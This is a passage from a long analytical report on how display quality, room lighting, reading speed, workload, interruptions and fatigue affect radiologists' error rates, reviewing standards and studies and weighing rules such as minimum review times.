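*Pixel pitch* is the distance between neighbouring pixels. A screen with a pitch of P millimetres can show at most 1/(2P) cycles per millimetre, where a cycle is one light line and one dark line. A pitch of 0.2 mm allows 2.5 cycles per millimetre, which is about the finest pattern a typical person can see from 60 cm away. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* states that smaller pixels therefore offer no advantage.

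Zooming in does more for fine detail than extra pixels. The eye is most sensitive to contrast in much coarser patterns, at around 0.5 cycles per millimetre, so enlarging an image can reveal faint detail that is invisible at true size. However, less of the enlarged image fits on the screen. The American standard suggests a diagonal of about 53 cm for diagnosis. A tablet with a 25 cm diagonal can fit only about a fifth of a chest x-ray shown at the same scale. The reader then has to move the image around and remember which parts they have covered, which could plausibly lead to more search errors.

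### What the professional standards recommend

The American standard and the British draft give almost the same numbers. Both set stricter values for *primary diagnosis*, in which the reader produces the official report, than for other viewing, such as a surgeon looking at a scan on the ward. The British draft calls this other viewing *clinical review*.

| Property | Primary diagnosis | Clinical review and other viewing |
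|---|---|---|
| Luminance, black to white | 1–350 cd/m² | 0.8–250 cd/m² |
| Deviation from the DICOM curve | Within 10% | Within 20% |
| Pixel pitch | About 0.2 mm | About 0.25 mm, or more at longer viewing distances |
| Room light | 25–75 lux | As well controlled as is practical (British draft) |

The values for mammography are stricter still, because the signs of breast cancer can be very small and faint. The British draft recommends 5 megapixels for it, compared with 3 for ordinary x-rays and 2 for CT and MRI. Both bodies want each screen tested at least once a year.

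The American College of Radiology's luminance values include reflected light, which it says should stay below a quarter of the screen's black level. A rule that copied only the lux range would miss this part of the standard. With Pollard's reflection coefficient, a screen with a black level of 1 cd/m² reaches the limit at about 36 lux, well inside the recommended range for the room. Above that limit, whoever calibrates the screen should allow for the reflection. The Royal College of Radiologists also considers the light that strikes the screen more important than the general level in the room. A window facing the monitor does more harm than lamps that point upwards from behind it.

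The two tiers reflect the different purposes of viewing. A primary report is legally binding, and its author has to look for any abnormality, however subtle. The British draft accepts weaker screens for clinical review because most of that work doesn't depend on finding subtle abnormalities, although doctors may still base treatment on what they see.

AI could blur this distinction. A hospital might argue that the software has already made the full reading and that the doctor who approves it is only doing a clinical review. It could then justify a 250 cd/m² screen in an ordinary office, and nobody would have searched the image under primary conditions. The Royal College makes no recommendations about AI algorithms, but its draft says that the end user is legally responsible for AI outputs. A person who carries that responsibility and has to notice what the software missed reasonably counts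 as doing primary work.

#### Phones and tablets

The Royal College notes that several tablets meet its minimum values for clinical review, and that studies have found the iPad no worse for some purposes, such as detecting a stroke on a head CT. Its main objection to tablets is their screen size. Users have to zoom in so far that they can examine only a small part of the image at once, which makes small or faint abnormalities harder to find. The problem is worse on phones, and messaging apps often compress images in ways that can add false detail.

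The draft therefore accepts mobile devices for clinical review when a doctor needs an urgent decision and has no better equipment available. It advises a second look later on proper equipment, so that an important decision doesn't rest on the mobile device alone. This kind of provisional sign-off could also be useful outside radiology.

The European Society of Radiology takes a similar position in its *ESR paper on the proper use of mobile devices in radiology* (2018). It advises against mobile devices for primary interpretation but accepts them for second opinions and for showing results at the bedside. One reason is that fingers cover part of the image and smear the glass. Another is that nobody can control the lighting everywhere a doctor might use a phone.

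The American standard has no separate rules for phones or tablets, but a 25 cm tablet would be much smaller than the screen size it recommends for diagnosis. The standard also warns of calibration problems and other faults with OLED screens, which are common in phones.

#### How binding the numbers are

None of these values is legally binding by itself. The American College of Radiology describes its standards as educational tools and "not inflexible rules or requirements of practice". Doctors may depart from them for good reason, such as limited resources, and the college suggests that those who depart substantially consider recording why. The college also warns against using the documents in lawsuits.

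Courts have treated that warning in different ways. In 2013, Iowa's Supreme Court refused to treat another of the college's standards as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy, a form of live x-ray imaging, and cited that standard's stated purpose. But in a 2003 Arizona case, a judge wrote in a concurring opinion that published standards can help a court decide what duty a doctor owed. A hospital that ignores the screen standard therefore takes some legal risk, even though no inspector will fine it.

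### Experiments with bright and dark rooms

In an experiment published in 2007, 79 experienced radiologists looked for fractures in 30 wrist x-rays on liquid crystal displays, in rooms lit at 480, 100, 40, 25 or 7 lux. Half of the x-rays showed a fracture. The radiologists told fractured wrists from sound ones more accurately at 25 and 40 lux than at 100 or 480 lux. They both missed fewer fractures and raised fewer false alarms, so they were not just more willing to report a fracture. At 7 lux, with little light except the monitor's, they did about as badly as at 100 and 480 lux.

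Expertise may not reliably make up for poor lighting. Specialists in bone and muscle injuries coped better with the wrong lighting, but *Ambient lighting* (2007), a companion study of chest images, found in a preliminary analysis that chest radiologists depended more on the room light. Exempting experts from a lighting rule on this evidence would be unwise.

The poor results at 7 lux are less intuitive, because less light reflects off the screen in a darker room. The Royal College gives two explanations. The eye has to readjust each time it moves between a bright screen and dark surroundings, and very low light makes the eye rely more on its rods, which work in the dark, and less on its cones, which detect fine detail.

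*Ambient illumination revisited* (2007) turned the first explanation into a model. It used pupil size to estimate the luminance to which a reader's eyes adapt when viewing a medical image, then compared this with the luminance of the surrounding walls. The two matched best with room light of 75–150 lux and moderately reflective walls. This range is hard to reconcile with the wrist experiment, in which readers already did worse at 100 lux. The model concerns eye comfort and does not directly predict missed fractures.

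Pollard and colleagues tested the idea on four chest radiologists, who each read 100 x-rays at 1 lux and again at 50 lux, at least two weeks apart. Half of the images contained a single faint nodule, about 9 mm across on average. If eye adaptation were a serious problem, the readers should have done better at 50 lux. Their average AUC was 0.608 at 1 lux and 0.581 at 50 lux, and none of the four improved in the brighter light. Total reading time fell from about 52 minutes to 45, but this could easily be chance.

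The researchers concluded that hospitals can raise room lighting to 50 lux without significantly harming detection. That describes the result fairly, but it is only weakly reassuring because the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC runs from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.03. A loss of 0.08 would have erased about three quarters of these readers' advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5). The readers were also used to dark rooms. The researchers recalibrated the screen to cancel the reflected light, so the experiment can't show what happens when a hospital raises the lighting without adjusting the screen.

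The American standard cites both the wrist experiment and Pollard's to support its range of 25–75 lux, but neither tested 75 lux. Pollard's readers did no clearly worse at 50 lux and the wrist readers did worse at 100, so an upper limit between the two is a reasonable guess rather than a measured threshold. The Royal College admits that the best level is unclear.

The evidence that office-level light impairs detection is stronger, although the effect depends on what the reader is looking for. *Soft-copy reading of digital chest radiographs*, by Uffmann, Prokop and colleagues, compared subdued light with 450 lux. The brighter light had no significant effect on the detection of ordinary nodules or patchy shadows. But the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.60 for very small nodules, and from 0.66 to 0.52 for fine lines, barely better than guessing. A monitor that automatically adjusted its luminance restored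 detection of the very small nodules (0.77) but not of the lines (0.53). A hospital that tested its rooms only with large, obvious abnormalities might wrongly conclude that the lighting didn't matter.

### The same x-rays on five screens

Liukkonen, Jartti and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of display type and room illuminance in chest radiographs*, tested both the screen and the room lighting. Five radiologists in Finland read 50 chest x-rays, of which 32 showed subtle disease and 18 showed none, as determined by CT scans or follow-up x-rays. Each radiologist read the whole set ten times, on five kinds of display, each at 16 and 510 lux, with up to a minute per image.

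| Display | Maximum luminance | Catch rate at 16 lux | Catch rate at 510 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer monitor, uncalibrated | About 206 cd/m² | 70% | 57% |
| Same model, calibrated | About 180 cd/m² | 69% | 58% |
| Tablet (third-generation iPad) | About 350 cd/m² | 67% | 62% |
| Medical monitor, 6 megapixels | About 380 cd/m² | 71% | 70% |
| Medical monitor, 3 megapixels | About 430 cd/m² | 72% | 71% |

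On the uncalibrated consumer monitor, the share of abnormal x-rays that readers caught was 13 percentage points lower in the bright room. They still correctly passed 84% of healthy x-rays, so they had not simply become more reluctant to report a finding. The room made almost no difference on the medical monitors.

Dimming the lights raised the catch rate on the cheap monitor from 57% to 70%. Replacing that monitor with a 6-megapixel medical one in the bright room had the same effect, and doing both raised the rate to only 71%. A hospital with a bright office and a cheap monitor could apparently get nearly all of the benefit by installing window blinds and a dimmer switch.

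Detection fell most for pneumothorax. In bright light, readers found 72% of cases on the 6-megapixel monitor, 48% on the tablet and 41% on the uncalibrated consumer monitor. This fits the calculation about dark greys, but the figures come from only seven patients. Nodule detection did not change significantly, consistent with Uffmann and colleagues' findings.

The experiment has some limitations. Because of technical faults, the researchers could use only 81% of the readings. They also pooled five people's judgements of the same few x-rays, so the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent readings. The radiologists used the cheapest displays first and the medical ones last, by which time they had seen every image several times, so learning could have raised the scores on the medical monitors. But this order makes the result in dim light more convincing,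 because the cheap monitor came within a point or two of the medical ones even though the radiologists used it first.

The comparison also does not separate the type of product from its brightness. Both consumer set-ups reached only about 200 cd/m², which is too dim even for clinical review under the American and British standards. The tablet was about as bright as a diagnostic screen should be, and it lost only 5 points in the bright room, a difference that could be due to chance. Liukkonen and colleagues conclude that consumer monitors and tablets are not suitable for reading chest x-rays in bright light. The narrower conclusion that dim screens are unsuitable fits their data at least as well.

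### How much to trust a finding of no difference

Other studies find that cheaper screens perform well in good conditions. In one, three radiologists looked for subtle fractures on 96 x-rays, using one consumer display and two medical ones, all calibrated to the DICOM curve. Accuracy varied more between the readers than between the displays. The researchers estimated that consumer displays could cut the cost of screens by 60–80%.

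In *Radiological interpretation of images displayed on tablet computers*, Caffery, Armfield and Smith (2015) reviewed 11 studies, ten of them on iPads. Catch rates on the tablets ranged from 84% to 98% in the studies that reported them, and nearly all the research teams concluded that tablets were no worse than the screens they were compared with. More recently, *Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine* found no significant difference in accuracy or speed between tablets and medical workstations when radiologists looked for brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels.

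These results are encouraging, but Caffery and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at risk of bias. Only six controlled the room light. About half compared the tablet with an ordinary monitor, so they could not show that a tablet is as good as a diagnostic one. Nine of the 11 used CT or MRI, whose images contain fewer pixels than a plain x-ray and are easier to fit on a small display. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a doctor using a tablet under the strip lights of an emergency department would spot a faint line on a chest x-ray.

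Most of the studies were also small. Suppose readers catch 75% of faults on one screen and 70% on a cheaper one, with 10% of the faults caught only on the better screen and 5% only on the cheaper one. That difference matters if the faults are missed haemorrhages. A researcher would need about 470 faulty cases, each read once on each screen, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The study of bone cracks had 56 abnormal x-rays and the Finnish one had 32. Using several readers helps, but five readings of one x-ray provide less information than one reading each of five x-rays.

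The studies can probably rule out a large effect, such as cheap screens halving the catch rate in a dim room, but not a loss of a few percentage points. A hospital can reasonably buy expensive monitors as a precaution, though their benefit is unproven.

### Whether a rule should name products or properties

A regulator could require a "medical-grade" monitor, or it could set requirements for screen luminance, reflection and room light and let the hospital decide how to meet them. The experiments support the second approach, since ordinary monitors did about as well as medical ones in dim rooms. The visibility of an image also depends on how much light the screen emits and reflects, which the second approach regulates directly. A rule that covered only the monitor would still allow a hospital to put it opposite a sunny window.

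The main objection to consumer screens is that their properties drift. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for Diagnostic Interpretation Displays* discourages using them for diagnosis because they usually lack internal controls to keep their luminance stable. According to the standard, they may perform acceptably at first, but keeping them that way can take extra resources, and some regulations don't permit them for mammography. The Royal College strongly recommends medical screens for radiology departments for similar reasons, but agrees that regular testing can overcome nearly all the shortcomings of cheaper ones.

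AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a news report from an imaging informatics conference, describes how Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, sent 52 workstations with consumer screens to radiologists for occasional work at home. Staff checked each screen before sending it out. The radiologists then had to run a calibration and look at a test pattern every month, which took about ten minutes.

The consumer screens deviated from the DICOM curve by more than 10% in 20% of checks, compared with 1.5% for recently installed diagnostic screens. Over six months, the share of consumer screens with overdue checks rose from 14% to 32%. In 10–15% of cases when a screen failed, the user did not fix it. The consumer screens cut the initial cost of a workstation by about 55%, but Katie Hulme, the physicist who presented the results, thought the extra support might cancel the saving. The monthly checks alone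 would take about 104 hours of radiologists' time a year if everyone did them.

This is a good reason to require proof of regular measurement, and a medical monitor that tests itself is a convenient way to comply. But AuntMinnie reports only how the screens drifted, not whether anyone missed a tumour because of it. Liukkonen and colleagues found that calibrating their consumer monitor made no significant difference to the overall detection rate. In dim light, readers found fewer cases of one group of lung conditions when the monitor was calibrated (65% against 76%). That difference may well be due to chance, but these results give little reason to think that patients are at risk when a screen strays 11% from the curve instead of 9%.

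The evidence is strongest for a rule against diagnostic work in brightly lit rooms, at least on dim screens. It is reasonable for a minimum luminance and weak for an exact calibration tolerance. The American College of Radiology says nobody has found that displaying more than the usual 256 shades of grey, a common selling point of expensive monitors, has any effect on diagnosis.

Hospitals can also audit room light, because most medical monitors contain a sensor that measures the light reaching the screen. The Royal College suggests collecting these readings to check that rooms stay within the recommended range, and a hospital could keep them alongside its sign-offs. Testing every screen on which a doctor might glance at a scan is much harder. The college calls this "daunting" and would start with the busiest places, such as emergency departments.

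A better study would vary screen brightness, calibration and room lighting separately. Radiologists would read the same cases at 200 and 350 cd/m², with and without calibration, and at about 50 and 500 lux, in random order so that learning didn't favour one set-up. The researchers would state in advance how large a loss of accuracy they would accept, and would include several hundred faulty cases, many of them with fine lines and faint shadows. They would report false alarms as well as the faults radiologists found.

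Some of the images should also carry AI marks, including wrong ones, because the room-light experiments tested people who searched without help from software. A bright room washes out the dark greys of an x-ray but leaves a coloured box around part of it visible. The reviewer can still see what the AI concluded but has less evidence for disagreeing, so poor viewing conditions might increase automation bias as well as ordinary misses.

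## Does less time per case mean more missed errors?

A reviewer who has to work much faster than usual will probably miss more. The best evidence for this is one small experiment, and the much larger studies of radiologists' workloads support it less than they seem to. Arguments about speed also tend to mix up the time spent on each case, the number of cases in a day, and the time lost to interruptions. Over a shift, the three fit together like this:

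average time per case = (hours worked − time lost to interruptions) ÷ number of cases

A radiologist who reads 34 CT scans in seven hours has about 12 minutes for each. If phone calls and breaks take up 90 minutes, the time per scan falls to under 10 minutes, and ten more scans would cut it to seven and a half.

Too little time per case, too many cases and interruptions could also each do harm separately. A long list may tire a reader who has plenty of time for every case, and a phone call can make a reader lose their place even if they get the lost time back. Limiting one also doesn't control the others. For example, a radiologist capped at 34 scans a day can still rush through them.

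### Why extra time helps less and less

Someone searching an image picks up evidence one glance at a time. In a crude model, every glance has the same small chance of revealing a fault, so the share of faults found rises quickly at first and then levels off:

catch rate = c × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time spent, τ (tau) sets how fast the search goes, and c is the highest share of faults the reader can catch, because they would miss some however long they looked. Suppose that c is 90% and τ is two minutes. The reader then catches 89% of faults in ten minutes, 83% in five and 64% in two and a half. The first halving of the time lowers the catch rate by about 7 percentage points, and the second lowers it by about 18. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest speed-up might barely change how many faults a careful reader catches, yet greatly reduce the number caught by a reader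 who is already hurrying.

The kind of fault also matters. Li and colleagues found that people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, and suspect that only more time and attention will reduce such errors. More of the misses recurred when targets were hard to see.

In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) tested how well observers detect cancer when viewing time is very short. Four observers viewed chest x-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people, for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 20%, the observers caught 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones in a quarter of a second, and 98% and 74% with unlimited time.

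Opponents of mandated limits cite this experiment because four seconds was sometimes about as good as unlimited time and a glimpse was enough for many obvious cancers. They argue that a minimum between a quarter of a second and four seconds would be useless. That's a fair point about a single x-ray, but the glimpses were not a good check. Guessing at that false-alarm rate would catch 20% of cancers, so 30% is barely better. With only a glimpse, observers also missed nearly a third of the cancers that they almost always found when they had time.

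A glimpse also gives the reviewer very little to act on. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016) report that radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after half a second, with accuracy equivalent to an AUC of about 0.76, but did no better than chance at locating the abnormality. A reviewer who sensed only that a case was abnormal could send it back for a second look but couldn't correct the report.

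### Reading CT scans at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center tested the effect of time per case directly. An experienced radiologist picked 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Five other radiologists each reported 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty in half the time, at workstations like those they used every day. At normal speed they averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan (Keen, *The tradeoff dilemma*, 2015), so the fast readings took about five minutes.

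At normal speed the five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%). At double speed they made 16 in 60 (27%).

This is a large effect if it is real. Reading all 60 scans at the normal pace took about five hours longer, so avoiding each major miss took roughly an extra half hour of a radiologist's time. In the earlier example of one extra minute per output, catching each extra fault took 11 to 33 hours, largely because only 1% of the outputs were faulty. Extra review time is much more useful where faults are common and serious.

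The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. If all 120 reports were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the reports came from only five people, and two of them made more mistakes than their colleagues at both speeds.

One of the five readers made fewer major misses when reading fast. With 12 scans at each speed, a single miss changes a reader's miss rate by 8 percentage points, so this could easily be luck. It could also mean that some people normally read more slowly than they need to, but the experiment is too small to tell.

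Five of the major misses at double speed came from the simplest group of scans. This is a problem for a rule that protects reading time only for complex cases, because nobody knows a scan is simple until someone has read it properly.

The experiment also didn't test a 10% speed-up or reading fast all day. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an average workload. Two commentators on reading speed, Muroff and Berlin, have a similar complaint about much of this literature. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they think small studies are fine as pilots but are a poor basis for claims about all radiologists.

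### Why busy shifts contain more errors

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* analysed 2,922,377 examinations from a teleradiology practice, where radiologists read scans sent from elsewhere. Checks had found 4,294 major errors, a rate of 0.15%. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Radiologists also worked faster on shifts with errors, reading 13 examinations an hour compared with 11 on other shifts.

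Busy shifts include more examinations, so they would produce more errors even if pace had no effect, and a slower pace might not have prevented any of these errors. For example, if one shift has 20 examinations and another has 100, and every examination carries the same small risk of error, the busy shift will produce about five times as many errors as the quiet one. The average shift has 60 examinations, but the average error happens on a shift with about 87.

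The same reasoning gives a prediction for the real data. If workload had no effect on accuracy, the average volume of a shift with an error would be roughly

mean + variance ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.2² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

The observed figure was 119, so the gap between 68 and 119 is almost exactly what we would expect if each examination carried the same risk of error on quiet and busy shifts. A similar calculation for pace, which assumes that all shifts are equally long, predicts about 15 examinations an hour on shifts with errors, but the observed figure was only 13.

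These findings don't prove that heavy workloads are harmless, because busy shifts may contain easier cases, which would hide a real effect. The timing of the errors is more suggestive of harm, since they occurred about nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. However, this may have more to do with tiredness than speed.

Ömer Kasalak and colleagues at the University of Groningen compared radiologists' workloads on days when they made errors with their own daily averages, which removes the differences between fast and slow readers. Across 49 CT reports that were later corrected, the radiologist's workload that day was 121% of their average, according to Allegretto in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* In 15 of the 49 cases, the workload was lower than usual. Errors didn't become more common towards the end of the day.

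This study has the same problem, because a day with more scans has more chances for error. That alone would produce the 121% figure if a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of about 46% of its average. Such variation is large but possible in a hospital where radiologists divide their time between scans and other duties.

Dividing errors by the number of examinations avoids this problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, did this for 643 errors by brain and spine specialists at an American teaching hospital. They found 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 26 examinations, and 2.58 on busier shifts. When they split the shifts into narrower ranges, the rate was 1.34 for shifts of up to 19 examinations and 3.03 for shifts of 67 to 90.

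The highest rate is 2.26 times the lowest, or 126% higher, not 226% higher as the paper states. On these figures, a limit of 19 examinations would cut the overall error rate of 2.36 by about 43%, rather than the 57% in the paper. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the strongest statistical result, which tends to exaggerate differences.

This is still the best of the workload studies, and the effect could be real. But the researchers didn't adjust for other differences between shifts, such as their length, and a limit of 26 examinations allows twice as much time per examination in a twelve-hour shift as in a six-hour one. They also detected only a fraction of the errors. If patients on busy shifts are more likely to have another scan soon afterwards, colleagues will find more of those shifts' errors. The mix of cases could bias the result the other way if, as Ivanovic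 and colleagues suspect, long lists contain more simple or normal scans.

They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift. In a nine-hour shift that is two or three an hour, well below the national guidelines they cite. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advised in 2012 that radiologists read up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two complex ones, and the Japanese College of Radiology advised up to four in 2022. A hospital that moved 1,000 examinations from shifts of 45 to shifts of 26 would need about 38 shifts instead of 22, and would record roughly one fewer error if the lighter load caused the lower error rate. The true reduction in errors would be larger, perhaps much larger, because most errors never reach the database.

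### Why errors can go with longer readings

*Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) compared 564 examinations that contained an error with 1,019 that didn't, matched by radiologist and type of examination. Those with errors had taken slightly longer (16.3 minutes against 14.8), the opposite of what might be expected if haste causes errors. They also came from busier shifts, with 50 examinations against 45.

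A difficult scan takes longer to read and is also easier to get wrong, so slow readings can have more errors even if every extra minute helps. The result therefore doesn't show that radiologists should read faster. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, the researchers suggest that complexity and interruptions may explain it. They also measured reading time from the end of the radiologist's previous report, so a ten-minute phone call would count as ten minutes of reading.

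A smaller comparison, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, found almost no difference in reporting time. CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, and those without took 25.0.

Observational data can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the time or the workload at random. Busy days may also have sicker patients, more phone calls and fewer colleagues to ask. Sokolovskaya's experiment assigned the pace, so it can separate the effect of speed from these other differences, even though it covered only 120 reports and the observational data covered three million examinations.

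### What interruptions cost

*Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (Williams and Drew, 2017) cites figures showing that radiologists are interrupted about every 12 minutes during working hours, and that on-call radiologists handle an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift. In the paper's own experiment, 26 students with no medical training searched chest CT scans for nodules. On half of the scans, they had to stop and solve ten maths problems.

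The interruption added 14 seconds (8%) to the search time, not counting the maths itself. It did not significantly change how many nodules the students missed. When they came back to the scan, they started in the quarter of the lung they had just left only 23% of the time, no better than chance. They then spent more of the next half minute looking at places they had already searched.

Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, tested the effect of phone calls on 18 radiologists. The phone rang about three minutes into certain CT cases, and a recorded caller asked for help with another patient. With the first call, radiologists spent 11.1 minutes on the interrupted case, excluding time spent on the other patient, and 8.8 minutes on a similar case without a call. They got 44% of the interrupted cases right and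 61% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The second call did not measurably increase the time spent or reduce accuracy.

After a call, radiologists spent more of the next 30 seconds looking at the dictation screen, probably to work out what they had already covered, and less looking at the images. In one case, a scan with a broken breastbone, one of the eight interrupted radiologists found the fracture, compared with six of the ten who were not interrupted. Drew and colleagues noticed this difference only when they went back through the results, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

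Interruptions may also make readers more likely to call a case normal. *The impact of interruptions on chest radiograph interpretation* reports that interruptions lowered accuracy on subtle abnormal cases and raised it on normal ones. A study of mostly normal x-rays could therefore have shown higher overall accuracy with interruptions.

Records from real night shifts are consistent with the fracture case. AHRQ PSNet's *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* describes research by Balint and colleagues in which trainees made more errors when calls were more frequent, averaging 4.2 calls in the hour before an error and 3.2 an hour on shifts without an error. However, more calls may simply mean that the hospital was busy.

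Overall, the experiments show added review time more clearly than reduced accuracy. But if the number of cases stays the same, extra time spent on one scan may leave less time for a patient later in the list.

### Fast experts and slow mistakes

Differences in speed between readers can reflect skill, so they don't show what happens when a single reader is hurried. Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006), in *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, tracked the eyes of radiologists, radiographers (who take the images) and novices as they looked for nodules in 120 chest x-rays. The radiologists made their decisions faster. Five of the radiographers repeated the test after six months of training and at least 500 cases, and were both faster and better at finding nodules. A uniform minimum time per case would therefore tend to slow the best readers most.

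In the experiment, people were also more likely to be wrong when they looked at a spot for longer before dismissing it as harmless. Half of the correct dismissals came within a second of looking at the spot, and every dismissal after more than three seconds of total viewing was wrong. Manning and colleagues suggest telling readers that a spot they look at for more than two seconds is probably not harmless. That advice may not work as well in ordinary practice, because nodules were common in the test, and long looks at harmless spots must happen more often when nearly all spots are harmless.

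Forcing people to slow down had no apparent effect on the number of errors when Wolfe and colleagues tried it in a laboratory search for rare targets, which did not use medical images. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, suggests a possible reason. If its title is right about the cause, a delay gives a bored reviewer more time to think about something else.

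Extra time can also do some harm. Christensen and colleagues found that the abnormalities trainee radiologists reported towards the end of a search were more likely to be false alarms than real. The extra time may still be worthwhile, since finding one cancer late in a search may outweigh several false alarms.

### About one second per image

The opponents of mandated limits base their figure of about a second per image on an American workload of 14,000 relative value units a year, the units that Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. After weekends and eight weeks of holiday, that is about 63 units a day. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis is worth 1.82 units, so a radiologist who read nothing else would read about 34 a day. With 679 images in an average CT examination and seven working hours, the time per image is

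25,200 seconds ÷ (34 × 679) ≈ 1.1 seconds

Taking off 90 minutes for breaks, calls and meetings leaves 0.86 seconds.

Sokolovskaya's radiologists took 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan, which would have been about 0.9 seconds per image if their scans were of average size. When they read at double speed, which would have been about 0.45 seconds per image, their major misses rose from 6 to 16.

The estimate is good evidence that a second per image is normal, so a court shouldn't treat that pace as careless in itself. It isn't evidence that a second is enough, but it does suggest that an ordinary day leaves little spare time. At their usual pace, those five radiologists would need nearly six hours to read 34 scans, so a hospital that added 17 more would have to lengthen the day or make them read faster.

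### What a timer on the approve button could do

Software could keep the approve button inactive until a minimum time has passed. The strongest reason to do this is to stop approvals too quick to be a check. With a 30-second minimum, Cigna's doctors would have needed 2,500 hours for their denials instead of 100, and they would have had much less reason to sign in batches.

The time needed to take in the material once can serve as a low minimum for review time. At 250 words a minute, a 103-word draft letter takes about 25 seconds to read, not counting time spent on the patient's record, so a doctor who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it. A minimum is harder to set for images because experts do get some information from a glimpse, but a radiologist who never opened a scan clearly didn't review it.

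A minimum review time can't make reviewers look at the evidence, and the timer keeps running when they are interrupted. In Drew's experiment, phone calls kept radiologists away from their case for 2.2 minutes on average, so a call of average length would satisfy a two-minute minimum even if the radiologist never looked at the images. A better design would count time only while the evidence is on the screen and the reviewer is scrolling or typing, and would require reviewers to open the sources that matter. It still couldn't show whether they had thought about what they saw.

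A more serious problem with high minimum review times is that they can take time away from difficult cases. Suppose that 11 of a radiologist's 34 scans need only two minutes each. A five-minute minimum adds 33 minutes of waiting, which the radiologist could have spent on the harder scans. Checking the average time over a session would avoid this, because reviewers could use the time they save on easy cases for difficult ones. But it would also let them approve a few cases without reading them, so each case would still need a very low minimum.

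### The data that would settle a number

To set a higher minimum, researchers would need to know how each reader's accuracy changes with time per case. They would give readers cases with known answers, assign the pace at random, and count both misses and false alarms. Testing several paces would be better than testing two, because it would help show where extra time stops improving accuracy much. Some cases should include AI advice, as hurried reviewers may rely on it more.

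Measuring the effect of pace separately for every reader would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in one person's catch rate from 90% to 80%, a researcher would need about 200 faulty cases at each pace. If one scan in five contained a fault, the reader would have to read 1,000 scans at each pace. Sokolovskaya's study had 12 per reader at each pace. At ten minutes per scan, the normal-pace half of the test would take about 167 hours. Detecting a five-point drop would take more than three times as long.

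A more realistic study would test many readers on fewer cases each, then estimate a curve for the whole group and how much individuals differ from it. A single minimum might be reasonable if they differ little, but if they differ a lot, a hospital would do better to set each person's workload from their own results, even if those are rough.

Testing daily limits requires a separate experiment. A hospital could randomly assign lists of, say, 25 or 35 scans to comparable shifts, then have other radiologists reread the same number of scans from each list without knowing which list they came from. Busy shifts would then not show more errors simply because they include more scans, and the results would not depend on which mistakes are easier for colleagues to discover.

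How long a reviewer should spend on each case depends on how many other patients are waiting and whether the hospital can hire someone else to read their scans. Even a perfect curve relating review time to the chance of finding a fault wouldn't include this information. The last minute on one scan might raise that chance by half a percentage point, while the first minute on the next patient's scan might raise it by thirty points.

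## Fatigue, night work and long runs of normal cases

A reviewer with plenty of time for each case can still miss faults after ten hours of work, at four in the morning, or after 200 cases without faults. People tend to use the word "fatigue" for at least five different problems like these, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | What happens | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness after a day's work | Concentration and judgement get worse over a long shift | Shorter shifts, or difficult cases first |
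| Eye strain | The eyes focus less accurately after hours at a screen | Regular rests from the screen |
| Disturbed body clock | The reviewer works at hours when most people sleep | Fewer night shifts, or a second check by day |
| Vigilance decrement | Detection falls during a single monitoring session | Shorter sessions, or a change of task |
| Prevalence effect | The reviewer misses a larger share of faults because faults are rare | A higher share of faulty cases |

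A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have all five problems at once, so researchers struggle to separate them. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) add in *Fatigue in radiology* that researchers often use "fatigue" and "sleepiness" interchangeably, and that very little research links scores on fatigue tests to radiologists' errors.

### Reading after a full day's work

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which showed one. Each reader did the test once before any clinical work and once after a day of clinical work. The average AUC fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after. The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work, and they reported more fatigue.

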